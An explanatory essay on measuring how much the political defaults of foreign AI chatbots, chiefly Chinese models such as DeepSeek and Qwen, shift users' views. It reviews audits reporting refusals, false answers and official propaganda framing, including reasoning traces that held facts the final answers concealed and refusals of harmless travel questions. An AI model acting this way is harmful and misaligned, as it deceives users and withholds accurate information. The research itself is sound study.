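# How much the built-in values of a widely used foreign AI model shift users' political views

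## What is being asked and how opinion effects are measured

The question is how much a foreign AI chatbot's answers change its users' political views. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek political questions that they would once have taken to a search engine or a newspaper. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text and that its developer then trains further to answer in some ways and avoid others. Most of the widely used models come from American or Chinese companies, so a person in Kenya, Estonia or Brazil who asks a chatbot about politics usually gets an answer shaped by another country's engineers, laws and writings.

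In January 2025, Hong Kong Free Press asked two chatbots whether Taiwan is a country, and Global Voices' *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025) reproduces their answers. DeepSeek, which is Chinese, called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory" and, writing in the first person plural, expressed a commitment to peaceful reunification. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, said the matter was complex and distinguished Taiwan's independence in practice from its contested legal status. The answers were similar thirteen months later, when MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative American campaign group, put the same question to eight chatbots. DeepSeek answered with an unqualified no, while ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and others did not answer directly. The exception was a test version of Elon Musk's Grok, whose answer began "Yes, Taiwan is a country."

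The student received each model's value default, which is the political content of its answers when neither the user nor the company deploying the model has asked for a slant. This default can appear even in answers to questions that aren't political. When CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, asked Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, what Taiwan's national cuisine is like, Qwen opened its answer by stating that Taiwan belongs to China (*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 2026). Refusals and omissions are also part of the default. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* describes asking DeepSeek whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China. DeepSeek replied with a polished statement about mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave recent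 examples.

ChatGPT's hedged answer is also a default, and whether it looks neutral depends on the reader's own position. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, scored 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan and passed an answer only if it acknowledged the island's sovereignty and self-government. An examiner in Beijing would reverse those marks. A model's default can also change with the language of the question. Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time.

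Because there is no agreed neutral point, the useful measure is the slant gap, the distance between the foreign model's answer and the answer the user would otherwise have got from another model, a search engine or the press. For the student in Nairobi, the gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT is moderate, and the gap between DeepSeek and Grok is about as wide as it could be. Sometimes there is no gap. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot both repeated a false claim that millions had. DeepSeek cited Russian state media, and Copilot cited a fake news site.

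A foreign model is one developed by a company outside the user's country. People may use it through the developer's own app or, without knowing it, through a local product. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, run them and alter them. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) put 300 politically sensitive questions in Chinese to models that Japanese firms had built by retraining the Chinese model Qwen. The retrained models refused or hedged 11.7% of the time, compared with 40.7% for the Chinese models and 5.8% for Western ones, so retraining had removed most of the reticence but not all. Colville, Yang and colleagues point out in *Guided Intelligence* that licences often let local firms avoid disclosing which model they use. One of their cases is NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that runs on DeepSeek.

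The dominant foreign chatbot in most countries is American, although most of the worry about foreign chatbots concerns China. According to NewKerala's *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* (2026), consumers and businesses worldwide overwhelmingly prefer American models, and DeepSeek's downloads have fallen from 171 million to 35 million. Download counts exclude Chinese models built into other firms' products, so they somewhat understate China's reach. Even so, a student in Nairobi is more likely to use ChatGPT, which is also foreign there, than DeepSeek.

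### The quantity to estimate

The quantity sought is the change in a person's views that comes from using this model rather than the likely alternative. Write V for the person's view on some political question, on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of the foreign model's defaults is then

V(foreign model) − V(likely alternative)

for the same person at the same time. Only one of the two terms ever happens, which is where most of the difficulty comes from.

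This differs from the effect of using any AI, which is V(foreign model) − V(no AI). In an invented example, a woman who uses no chatbot rates China's government at 40. After a year with an American model she would have rated it at 43, perhaps because chatbots explain things calmly and at length, and after a year with a Chinese model at 45. Using the Chinese model has an effect of 5 points, but 3 of those would have come from the American model too, so the value defaults account for 2. A study that compares the Chinese model with no chatbot would measure the full 5 points.

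The definition also excludes propaganda campaigns that use AI. When a government's operatives tell a model to write fake news articles, they have asked for the slant, and the people who read the articles may never use a chatbot. Trials of instructed persuasion, in which researchers tell a model to change the participant's mind, are excluded too. They show how models can influence opinion when instructed to, but give only indirect evidence of what models do without such instructions.

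Whether a government intended the defaults is a separate question, and it is hard to settle from the models' answers alone. The Estonian service concludes from DeepSeek's replies that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West. Ko suspects deliberate tuning for foreign audiences, because DeepSeek's chat model passed only one of ten Taiwan questions in English but five of ten in Chinese. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked hundreds of questions and found the reverse: Chinese models took more pro-China positions in Chinese than in English. 陳 (2026), in *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a Japanese audit that put 15 diplomatic and security questions to nine models, and relays its warning that counting answers which match Beijing's position cannot show whether China meant to influence the models.

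A model's political slant may also be a by-product of domestic regulation. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public inside China to uphold "core socialist values". If a company trains a model to satisfy those rules and then releases it worldwide, users in Kenya get the same slant even if nobody planned to persuade them. The reason for the slant makes no difference to the size of its effect on users.

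Between the model's answer and a changed opinion lie four links:

- Slant is the size of the gap between this model's answer and the alternative's.
- Reach is the share of people who actually put a question to the model on which such a gap exists.
- Response is how far one such exposure moves the person's view.
- Retention is the fraction of that immediate movement still present after a stated time, such as a month.

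The total effect is the product of several factors, including how slanted the model's answers are and how often users ask about the topic, so one small factor is enough to keep the total small. For example, a model can be extremely slanted on Tiananmen and have no effect in a country where nobody asks about it.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

The cheapest study would be a survey. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45% of DeepSeek users in some country favour closer ties with China, against 30% of everyone else. DeepSeek might have caused the 15-point difference, but it might equally exist because people who choose a Chinese app may already like China, distrust America or work for a firm that trades with China. Users annoyed by DeepSeek's refusals will also tend to leave, so the remaining users will look more sympathetic to China each month even if nobody has changed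 their mind. Comparing users with non-users of the same age, education and party helps, but the survey probably didn't record why people chose DeepSeek, and those reasons could still explain the difference.

Advertising researchers encountered this problem long ago. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence on persuasive messages, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) note that studies correlating advertising budgets with sales often find large effects. But firms choose when to advertise, so the correlation may reflect those choices more than the effect of the advertisements. Researchers who instead reviewed large numbers of field experiments concluded that a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect.

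Random assignment deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who uses which chatbot, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, even traits nobody measured, so a later difference in their views comes from the chatbot or from chance. Ruling out chance can take a very large sample when the effect is small. In one trial in DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey, researchers randomly assigned more than 1.5 million Yahoo users to see or not see a retailer's advertisements. Purchases were 3% higher in the group assigned to see them, but the researchers could not rule out chance as the explanation.

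Researchers who use random assignment must also decide which groups to compare. Before the 2005 election for governor of Virginia, Gerber and colleagues gave randomly chosen households a subscription to the left-leaning *Washington Post* or the right-leaning *Washington Times*. The self-reported Democratic share of the vote rose by 11.2 percentage points among people who got the *Post*. It also rose among those who got the *Times*, though not significantly. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that both papers may have carried news that made the Democrat look better than expected. Part of the *Post*'s effect may therefore have come from reading any newspaper that month, so isolating the effect of slant requires comparing *Post* readers with *Times* readers. Researchers testing a chatbot must likewise choose between a control group that uses a rival chatbot and one that uses none.

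Researchers can't randomly assign radio stations to a country's listeners, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an accident, such as hills blocking a signal, takes the place of random assignment. In *Cross-border media and nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011) studied villages in eastern Croatia, some of which could receive nationalist public radio from Serbia while others nearby could not. The stations broadcast for Serbs in Serbia, but Croats understand the language. Where the signal was available, 78% of the people surveyed said they listened at least occasionally, largely for music and other non-political programmes. This is a fair parallel to someone who uses a chatbot for homework and occasionally asks it about the news.

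The design depends on reception being accidental. The researchers used an ordinary receiver to record which of 139 villages got the signal, and reception was unrelated to every village characteristic they had data on. Their second measure, signal strength calculated from terrain and transmitters, was correlated with distance from the border and with the share of people disabled by the war, but adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates. They also checked Hungarian radio, which crosses the same border in a language few Croats understand. If more nationalist villages simply had better reception, the Hungarian signal would also have predicted nationalist votes, but it did not.

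Chatbots offer fewer natural experiments than radio and television. Hills block some broadcast signals, which lets researchers compare similar people with and without reception, but terrain doesn't determine who can use an app in the same way. Several governments have banned DeepSeek, which allows comparisons before and after a ban, but a government that bans a Chinese app probably answers to voters who were already wary of China. Evidence on chatbots therefore has to rely on trials, which are mostly short, while the evidence on years of ordinary exposure comes from radio and television.

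### The persuasion rate

To compare messages that reached very different numbers of people, economists use the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow define as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here y is the share of a group that behaves in the way the message promotes, e is the share the message reached, and T and C stand for the treated and control groups. y0 is the share who would behave that way without the message.

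Suppose a foreign station that supports one party reaches 50% of people in one region and 10% in a second, the control region. The party gets 24% of the vote in the first region and 20% in the control region. Exposure differs by 40 points and the vote by 4, so each additional 10 points of exposure go with 1 more point of the vote. Without its 10 points of exposure, the control region's vote for the party would be 19%, which is y0. Then f = 100 × (0.04/0.40) × (1/0.81), or about 12%.

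Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people in the first region, 190 would have voted for the party without the station and 810 would not. The station reaches half of those 810, or 405 people, and adds 50 votes for the party. Fifty out of 405 is about 12%.

A persuasion rate of 12% sounds alarming next to a 4-point difference in votes, and the gap can be much wider. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one point. If only a tenth of the target group received it, and 80% of people would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. In real cases, too, the rate is a poor guide to the size of the national effect. When Fox News arrived on local cable systems in the United States, the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote rose by about 0.4 points, for a persuasion rate of 11.6%. The *Washington Post* subscriptions moved the vote by 11.2 points, nearly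 thirty times as much, for a rate of 20%. Most of the difference between the two vote shifts comes from how many people the message reached.

The formula can be rearranged to give the change in a whole country's vote, which is the persuasion rate times the share of voters exposed times the share not yet convinced. If the station in the example reached only 3% of the country's voters, its 12% persuasion rate would shift the national vote by 0.3 points. For a chatbot, the people exposed are those who have asked a question to which it gives a slanted answer, and there are usually far fewer of them than people who have the app.

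DellaVigna and Gentzkow's derivation of the rate also assumes that exposure is random and that everyone is equally persuadable. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal rate as the chance that a person who would not act without the message acts with it, and finds that the usual measure often overstates this rate. This can happen if the people a station newly reaches were more hostile to the party than average. More of them were then left to convince than the formula assumes, so the same 50 converts are a smaller fraction of those left to convince. Published rates are probably better read as upper estimates than as exact ones.

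### Votes, points and standard deviations

Chatbot trials seldom observe votes. Most ask people for their opinions before and after the treatment, or compare the opinions of two groups. They then report an attitude shift, which is the average change the treatment caused on an opinion scale, in points out of 100. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey leaves out research whose main outcomes are self-reported attitudes, so studies of media and votes largely measure different things from studies of chatbots.

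A shift in attitudes does not translate into a change in votes at a fixed rate, because a small shift changes the votes only of people who were close to switching. Suppose everyone above 50 on some scale votes yes. In a polarised country where half the people sit at 20 and half at 80, a uniform upward shift of 3 points changes no votes. In a country where 10% of people sit between 47 and 50, the same shift raises the yes vote by 10 percentage points. Behaviour can also change when measured attitudes do not. The Virginia experiment found a large change in the reported vote but no consistent effect on most of its survey measures.

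Many papers instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread in the group under study. A 4-point shift is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, but 0.13 if it is 30. Two trials with the same shift in points can therefore report different effects because one had a more divided sample. Converting an effect back to points requires that study's standard deviation.

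An average can also hide movement in opposite directions. If 60% of a chatbot's users move 5 points towards China and 40% move 5 points away, the mean shift is 1 point, the same as if every user had moved 1 point towards China. Researchers disagree about whether persuasion divides people in this way. Peisakhin and Rozenas, in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared Ukrainian settlements that did and did not receive Russian television before the elections of 2014. Voters already sympathetic to Russia were the most likely to be swayed, while voters hostile to it either did not move or moved away. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues instead that people of all views respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount. Ukraine in 2014 may be an unusual place to test this, because Russia annexed Crimea that year.

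## What Chinese models refuse, omit and endorse

A Chinese company needs government approval to offer a chatbot to the public in China, and approval depends partly on how the chatbot answers political questions. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the system. The August 2023 rules demand "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. A service that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The companies do the censoring and the regulator checks on them, as was already the case for social media. In a campaign between April and July 2025, for example, the regulator had firms drop questionable data sources and improve the software that blocks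 sensitive content.

According to CEIAS, a company seeking approval submits 2,000 questions covering the risk categories in a national technical standard, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. Refusals and answers within state-approved limits both count as acceptable, so each company can choose between them, and different companies have chosen differently. The standard also caps refusals of harmless questions at 5%, but companies probably write those questions themselves, so a model can pass and still refuse many harmless questions that sound political. Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

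ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes two layers of control. Developers train the model further until its answers fit the official standard of political correctness, and they add a filter that reacts to terms such as the names of leaders. Users abroad who download an open-weight model may avoid the filter, which can run on the company's own servers, but they still get the effects of the training. *R1dacted*, a study that CEIAS summarises, ran DeepSeek's R1 model from its downloaded parameters and still found censorship.

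Chinese developers can also use Chinese tests of political correctness. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen had taken such tests, but Meta's Llama had not. Researchers at Chinese universities, rather than the regulator, seem to have written the tests.

### Refusals, omissions and official framing

A model can show a value default by refusing to answer, by leaving out facts or saying something false, or by using official framing, which means adopting a government's position or vocabulary as its own.

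Refusals are easy to recognise. In Pan and Xu's tests, ChatGLM, an early Chinese model, apologised and said that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information". Baidu's Ernie Bot responded to some questions by suggesting a change of topic, and then erased the conversation. Models can also refuse questions that are not obviously political. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

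Omissions and falsehoods are harder to spot. One Chinese model's response to Pan and Xu described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. A third answer disputed the question's premise, saying that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist.

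DeepSeek's reasoning models at least sometimes have the information they leave out of their answers. These models write out their working before they answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara compared this working with the final answers in a 2025 paper summarised by CEIAS. The working contained sensitive facts that were reworded or missing in the final answers.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, gave a good example of official framing when CEIAS asked it how Australia views the international order. It wrote one bland sentence about Australia, then moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China and "a community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's slogan. Much of an answer like that is too vague to be false, so a fact-checker would find little to correct.

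Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, points out that a refusal at least shows the user that the topic is off limits. The user can then ask elsewhere, but someone who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist has no reason to do so unless they already know that is false. Pan and Xu add that well-informed people often ask sensitive questions to test the model and learn little from the reply, while people who wanted the facts lose out. Refusals are therefore probably the least persuasive form of slant, although the easiest to count.

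### Pan and Xu's nine models

Pan and Xu's study is probably the most careful audit of Chinese models. An audit scores models' answers to fixed questions but doesn't measure any effect on people. Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions in Chinese in June 2023 and translated them into English. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually before blocking the whole site in 2015. Nearly all the questions take the form "Please tell me about" a topic, such as the man who faced the tanks in 1989, a protest over lead poisoning or George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

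They asked four Chinese and five American models these questions, generally in 100 separate conversations each. These are the results for questions in Chinese.

| Model | Origin and date | Refusals | Average characters per answer, without refusals | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China, 2023 | 60% | 337 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China, 2025 | 36% | about 405 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China, 2023 | 32% | about 250 | about 18% |
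| ChatGLM | China, 2023 | 10% | 447 | about 8% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | US, 2023 | 2.8% | 328 | not scored |
| Llama 2 | US, 2023 | under 3% | 318 | not scored |
| GPT-4 | US, 2023 | under 3% | about 385 | 6–10% |
| GPT-3.5 | US, 2023 | 0% | about 515 | about 6% |
| GPT-4o | US, 2025 | 0% | about 980 | 6–10% |

Chinese models refuse far more questions than American models do, and every Chinese model's refusal rate is above the American range. According to Pan and Xu's supporting material, the models most often refused questions about democracy movements such as the Tiananmen protests, followed by ethnic issues and local unrest. They seldom refused questions about China's leaders and policies.

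The differences are less clear on the other two measures, length and accuracy. Chinese models gave shorter answers, but much of that difference comes from their short refusals. Excluding refusals, the Chinese models' answers average about 360 characters and the American models' about 505. GPT-4o accounts for most of this gap, and without it the American average falls to about 390. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot were clearly less accurate than the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5.

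Pan and Xu then asked whether gaps in training data, rather than regulation, could explain the refusals. Decades of censorship have reduced the Chinese text available for training, so a model might know little about a protest because few Chinese websites mention it. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Training data is therefore probably not the whole explanation, because if it were, the language of the question would be expected to matter more than where the model was made.

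Weaker engineering could also explain the refusals and shorter answers. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 of the 145 questions, on topics that China's censored search engine, Baidu, covers freely, such as Deng Xiaoping, the 1911 revolution and the law on charities. Chinese models refused these far less often, and their answers were about as long as those of most American models. Weaker engineering would presumably have affected these answers too.

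The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect and refused least of the four models, which also suggests that the rules increased refusals. Pan and Xu treat this evidence cautiously because academics developed ChatGLM and may have had other priorities. They also say their study cannot show that regulation caused the refusals.

The study's main weakness here is its age. The questions stop in mid-2023, and seven of the nine models date from that year, several generations ago. The study is better evidence that Chinese models show the state's influence than of how one would answer someone in Nairobi today.

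### From refusing to endorsing

Most of the early audits followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on around 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often and most bluntly, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them badly misleading. NewsGuard asked five Chinese chatbots about ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread in the first seven months of 2025, including the claim that Taiwan's president holds a mainland identity card. In English, the chatbots repeated the false claims 40% of the time, debunked them 40% of the time and gave no real answer 20% of the time. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American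 models did, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

After DeepSeek's debut, most reports were about its unwillingness to discuss Tiananmen or the detention of Uyghurs, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). Two new reports in February 2026 were instead about Chinese models spreading narratives friendly to Beijing.

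Ozerov published the most recent comparison in October 2026 for Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models. Ozerov scored free-form answers from 25 models on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer counted as pro-China if it agreed with official positions, put the Chinese government in a good light by Western liberal standards, or sided with government authority on a question of values.

The six most pro-China models in the ranking are, in order, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3.8 Max, Hy4 Preview, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Chinese models take eight of the first nine places, and South Korea's Solar Pro 4 takes the other. Chinese and foreign models are more mixed further down. China's MiMo V2.6 Pro, for example, ranks as less pro-China than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and two other American models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Musk's Grok 4.7 come last. Chinese models don't always defend their government.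 When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Beijing company Z.ai, whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes" and listed the organisations that have documented the violations.

Ozerov found that refusal is not the main way the slant appears. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses many political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and often endorse the official position instead. The German company Aleph Alpha found a similar difference between models in September 2026, Jarvis AI reports. It put 967 hand-picked questions on topics sensitive in China to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and sorted the replies into balanced answers, statements of the party's position, evasions and refusals. Only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced, depending on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. For comparison, Anthropic's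 Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and the French model Mistral Small 92%.

Chinese companies may well have changed how they censor, but none of these audits tested the models of 2023 and 2026 on the same questions. In NewsGuard's 2025 test, replies that repeated falsehoods already outnumbered non-answers two to one, and Ernie and Qwen were already writing long, misleading replies. Part of the apparent shift probably comes from attention moving away from DeepSeek, which has refused many questions throughout.

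Refusal rates also vary widely with the questions. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of a set of political prompts, about a third of its rate on Aleph Alpha's questions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. So an American model can refuse as often as a Chinese one on politics in general, as opposed to the topics Beijing censors.

Slant on questions about their own countries may matter more to people outside China than slant on Tiananmen, because they presumably ask about their own countries more often. In April 2026, CEIAS tested for this kind of slant by asking DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, surveillance and the treatment of minorities. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the answer stuck to the country in question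 and 3 meant it barely mentioned that country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric.

Excluding answers about Taiwan, which CEIAS analysed separately, 551 of the 5,760 English answers (roughly one in ten) scored 2 or 3. About two thirds of those were complete diversions. The topic affected the scores far more than the country did, and questions about China's friends and rivals got much the same treatment. On political opposition, Kimi diverted 69% of the time and DeepSeek 19%. When CEIAS asked for a country's policy on Taiwan, GLM diverted 42% of the time and the other three models between 75% and 86%, with Qwen diverting most often. Questions about food, geography and education got clean answers except when they concerned Taiwan.

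This fits the approval system. A company that trains its model to respond safely to words such as "opposition" and "human rights" has little reason to teach it to treat questions about Estonia differently. But an earlier China Media Project investigation, which CEIAS summarises, suggests that at least one model does distinguish between countries. Qwen3 generated rules for itself such as "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world" when the question concerned China, and "neutral and objective" when it concerned Kenya, Belgium or the United States. Qwen was also among the models that diverted less often in CEIAS's test, except on questions about Taiwan.

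### How language and setting change the answer

The slant of newer models often depends on language, which matters because most people outside China don't write to chatbots in Chinese. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found that its answers went along with an average of about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese figure was similar to that of the most censored DeepSeek model CAISI had tested. CAISI had enlarged its question set by then, so these scores can't be compared with those of September 2025. There is no obvious successor to them either, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

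When CEIAS repeated its test in Mandarin, the share of answers on the ten most sensitive topics that drifted substantially towards China rose to 59%, from 24% in English. Kimi's share rose from 41% to 83%, DeepSeek's from 35% to 75% and GLM's from 8% to 62%, while Qwen's stayed at about 14%. The gap Ozerov found between answers in Chinese and English also appeared between Chinese and Russian or Spanish. Most models had this gap, including American ones, probably in part because they learn from Chinese text that state media helped to write. The gap was much larger in the Chinese models. Answers were slightly less pro-China in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong, than in the mainland's Simplified script.

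Older audits disagree. NewsGuard found nearly identical behaviour in English and Mandarin, and *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. Pan and Xu found a small language effect, which falls somewhere in between. The models may have changed, or the newer audits may measure something that varies more with language, since Pan and Xu counted refusals whereas CEIAS and CAISI scored the content of the answers. On balance, the newer results deserve more weight because they cover models closer to those people now use and three separate groups agree on the direction of the effect.

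Chinese models can show a strong slant even in English, where it is weaker. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan through European companies that offer AI models, and collected more than 4,400 answers in three languages. The version of GLM that the French company Mistral offers alongside its own models gave propaganda or a refusal 64% of the time in Chinese and 47% of the time in English. The English figure is far above the 8% that CEIAS measured for GLM-5, probably because CEIAS asked mostly about other countries' affairs, while Mendès France asked about Beijing's most sensitive subjects. Modified and distilled versions (models trained on another model's answers) can also behave differently. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes one that acknowledged the detention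 of Uyghurs, although the DeepSeek model it was derived from did not.

The language of a question can also introduce a third country's slant into the answer. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an audit in which the group Policy Genome asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. The answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of DeepSeek's answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points.

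Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking and what answer that person expects. To test this, Ozerov changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, to say that the model was deployed inside a company in a particular country. Telling models they were in the United States generally made them less pro-China, and some gave answers more favourable to China when told they were in mainland China. A Kenyan firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on Qwen and mentions Kenya in its system prompt might therefore get less pro-China answers than an audit of the model without a system prompt would suggest. This is a guess, because Ozerov tested only the United States, mainland China, Russia and Taiwan.

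Chinese models also respond differently when used as agents, meaning that they run inside software that lets them carry out tasks such as editing files. When Ozerov asked the questions through two coding-agent programs, the models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less and leaned less towards China overall. Perhaps the training that produces the slant used ordinary conversations and carries over poorly to other settings.

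Models can use the Chinese government's vocabulary even when nobody has asked a political question. On some tasks that only touched on politics, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted Beijing's terminology implying that Taiwan is part of China. People who copy such output into a report or slide may pass it on without noticing.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The people who run these audits usually have a stake in the outcome. Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and so gains when Chinese models look untrustworthy, as Jarvis AI notes. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". These interests don't make the results wrong, but the score depends largely on which questions the auditor chooses, and a motivated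 auditor can find 100 that a Chinese model answers badly. Pan and Xu's approach guards against this best. They drew their topics from records of what censors had deleted or blocked and from published human rights reports, so they had less freedom to pick embarrassing examples.

Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. Under Ozerov's definition, an answer leans towards China if it agrees with an official position, and some official positions are true. A model could lose marks for accurately crediting the government with a large fall in poverty. CEIAS avoided this problem by scoring only whether answers brought in China where it didn't belong, so even a harsh attack on the United States would score 0 if it didn't use Beijing's framing. Its scores therefore leave out every other kind of bias and error. Aleph Alpha's figure for Claude raises the same difficulty. If 30% of an American model's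 answers on these topics also fail to count as balanced, Chinese influence can't explain all of a Chinese model's unbalanced answers, and the gap in slant is smaller than the headline figure of 17% to 41% suggests.

Auditors also treat refusals differently. Ozerov's charts let the reader count a refusal as neutral, as fully pro-China or not at all. On the neutral setting, a model can improve its score by refusing more, which might make the newest DeepSeek look better than it should. *Model Audit* excludes any prompt that the model refused in either language, so it measures slant only in the prompts that remain. US officials more sensibly gave Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 separate scores for whether they engaged with a question and how closely their answers matched Beijing's line, according to a Reuters report on a US government memo, published in The Standard as *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological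 bias memo shows*.

Most auditors now use another AI model to grade the thousands of answers they collect, and these graders have biases of their own. The grader in *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs* had instructions to measure bias towards China. Yet on whether Taiwan has the right to maintain independent universities, it gave Mistral a higher bias score than the Chinese model GLM-4.5-Air, citing a "pro-Taiwan/anti-CCP narrative" in Mistral's answer. CEIAS used Claude as its grader and asked each question once per language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various hosts that may add their own instructions. Its percentages for single models could therefore easily be somewhat inaccurate. Such errors probably can't explain the whole difference between 24% and 59%, though a grader that scores Mandarin answers more harshly than English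 ones would inflate it.

The answer format can distort results too. When Ozerov forced models to answer only yes or no, scores changed, sometimes substantially, and the models were much more likely to reason about the expected answer. People rarely restrict a chatbot to yes or no, so free-form answers better reflect what users see.

A larger problem than any of these is that most of the audits used mainly or entirely questions on sensitive topics, because that is where the slant is. Refusals fell sharply on Pan and Xu's 30 milder questions, and Aleph Alpha found that the same Chinese models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions with no direct link to China. A score of 60% on a sensitive question set therefore doesn't show how often users get slanted answers. If one real question in 200 resembled those in the audit (an invented figure) and a model slanted 60% of its answers to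 such questions, those slanted answers would make up about 0.3% of all its answers.

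## What Western models favour, and how far they differ from Chinese ones

American and European companies don't need a censor's approval to launch a chatbot, but their models have political defaults too. Researchers usually place these defaults on a left-right scale, and the result depends a good deal on how they measure them.

The most common method is a questionnaire. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models the Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions, in 14 languages. The larger versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Canadian model Aya all gave more left-wing and libertarian answers than the smaller versions did, though not in every language. English answers were among the most left-wing, while Turkish and Slovenian ones often stayed near the centre. A test like this can exaggerate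 a lean, because some of the answers it counts as left-wing are also common among conservatives. For example, plenty of conservatives would agree that globalisation should serve humanity rather than transnational corporations.

Another method places models on the same scale as real politicians. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models respond to 1,221 bills as members of Congress, to court cases as Supreme Court justices and to survey questions as voters. Most models were moderate on average, but the same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another. A user who asks about only one of those issues therefore gets a strongly slanted answer, even though the model is moderate on average.

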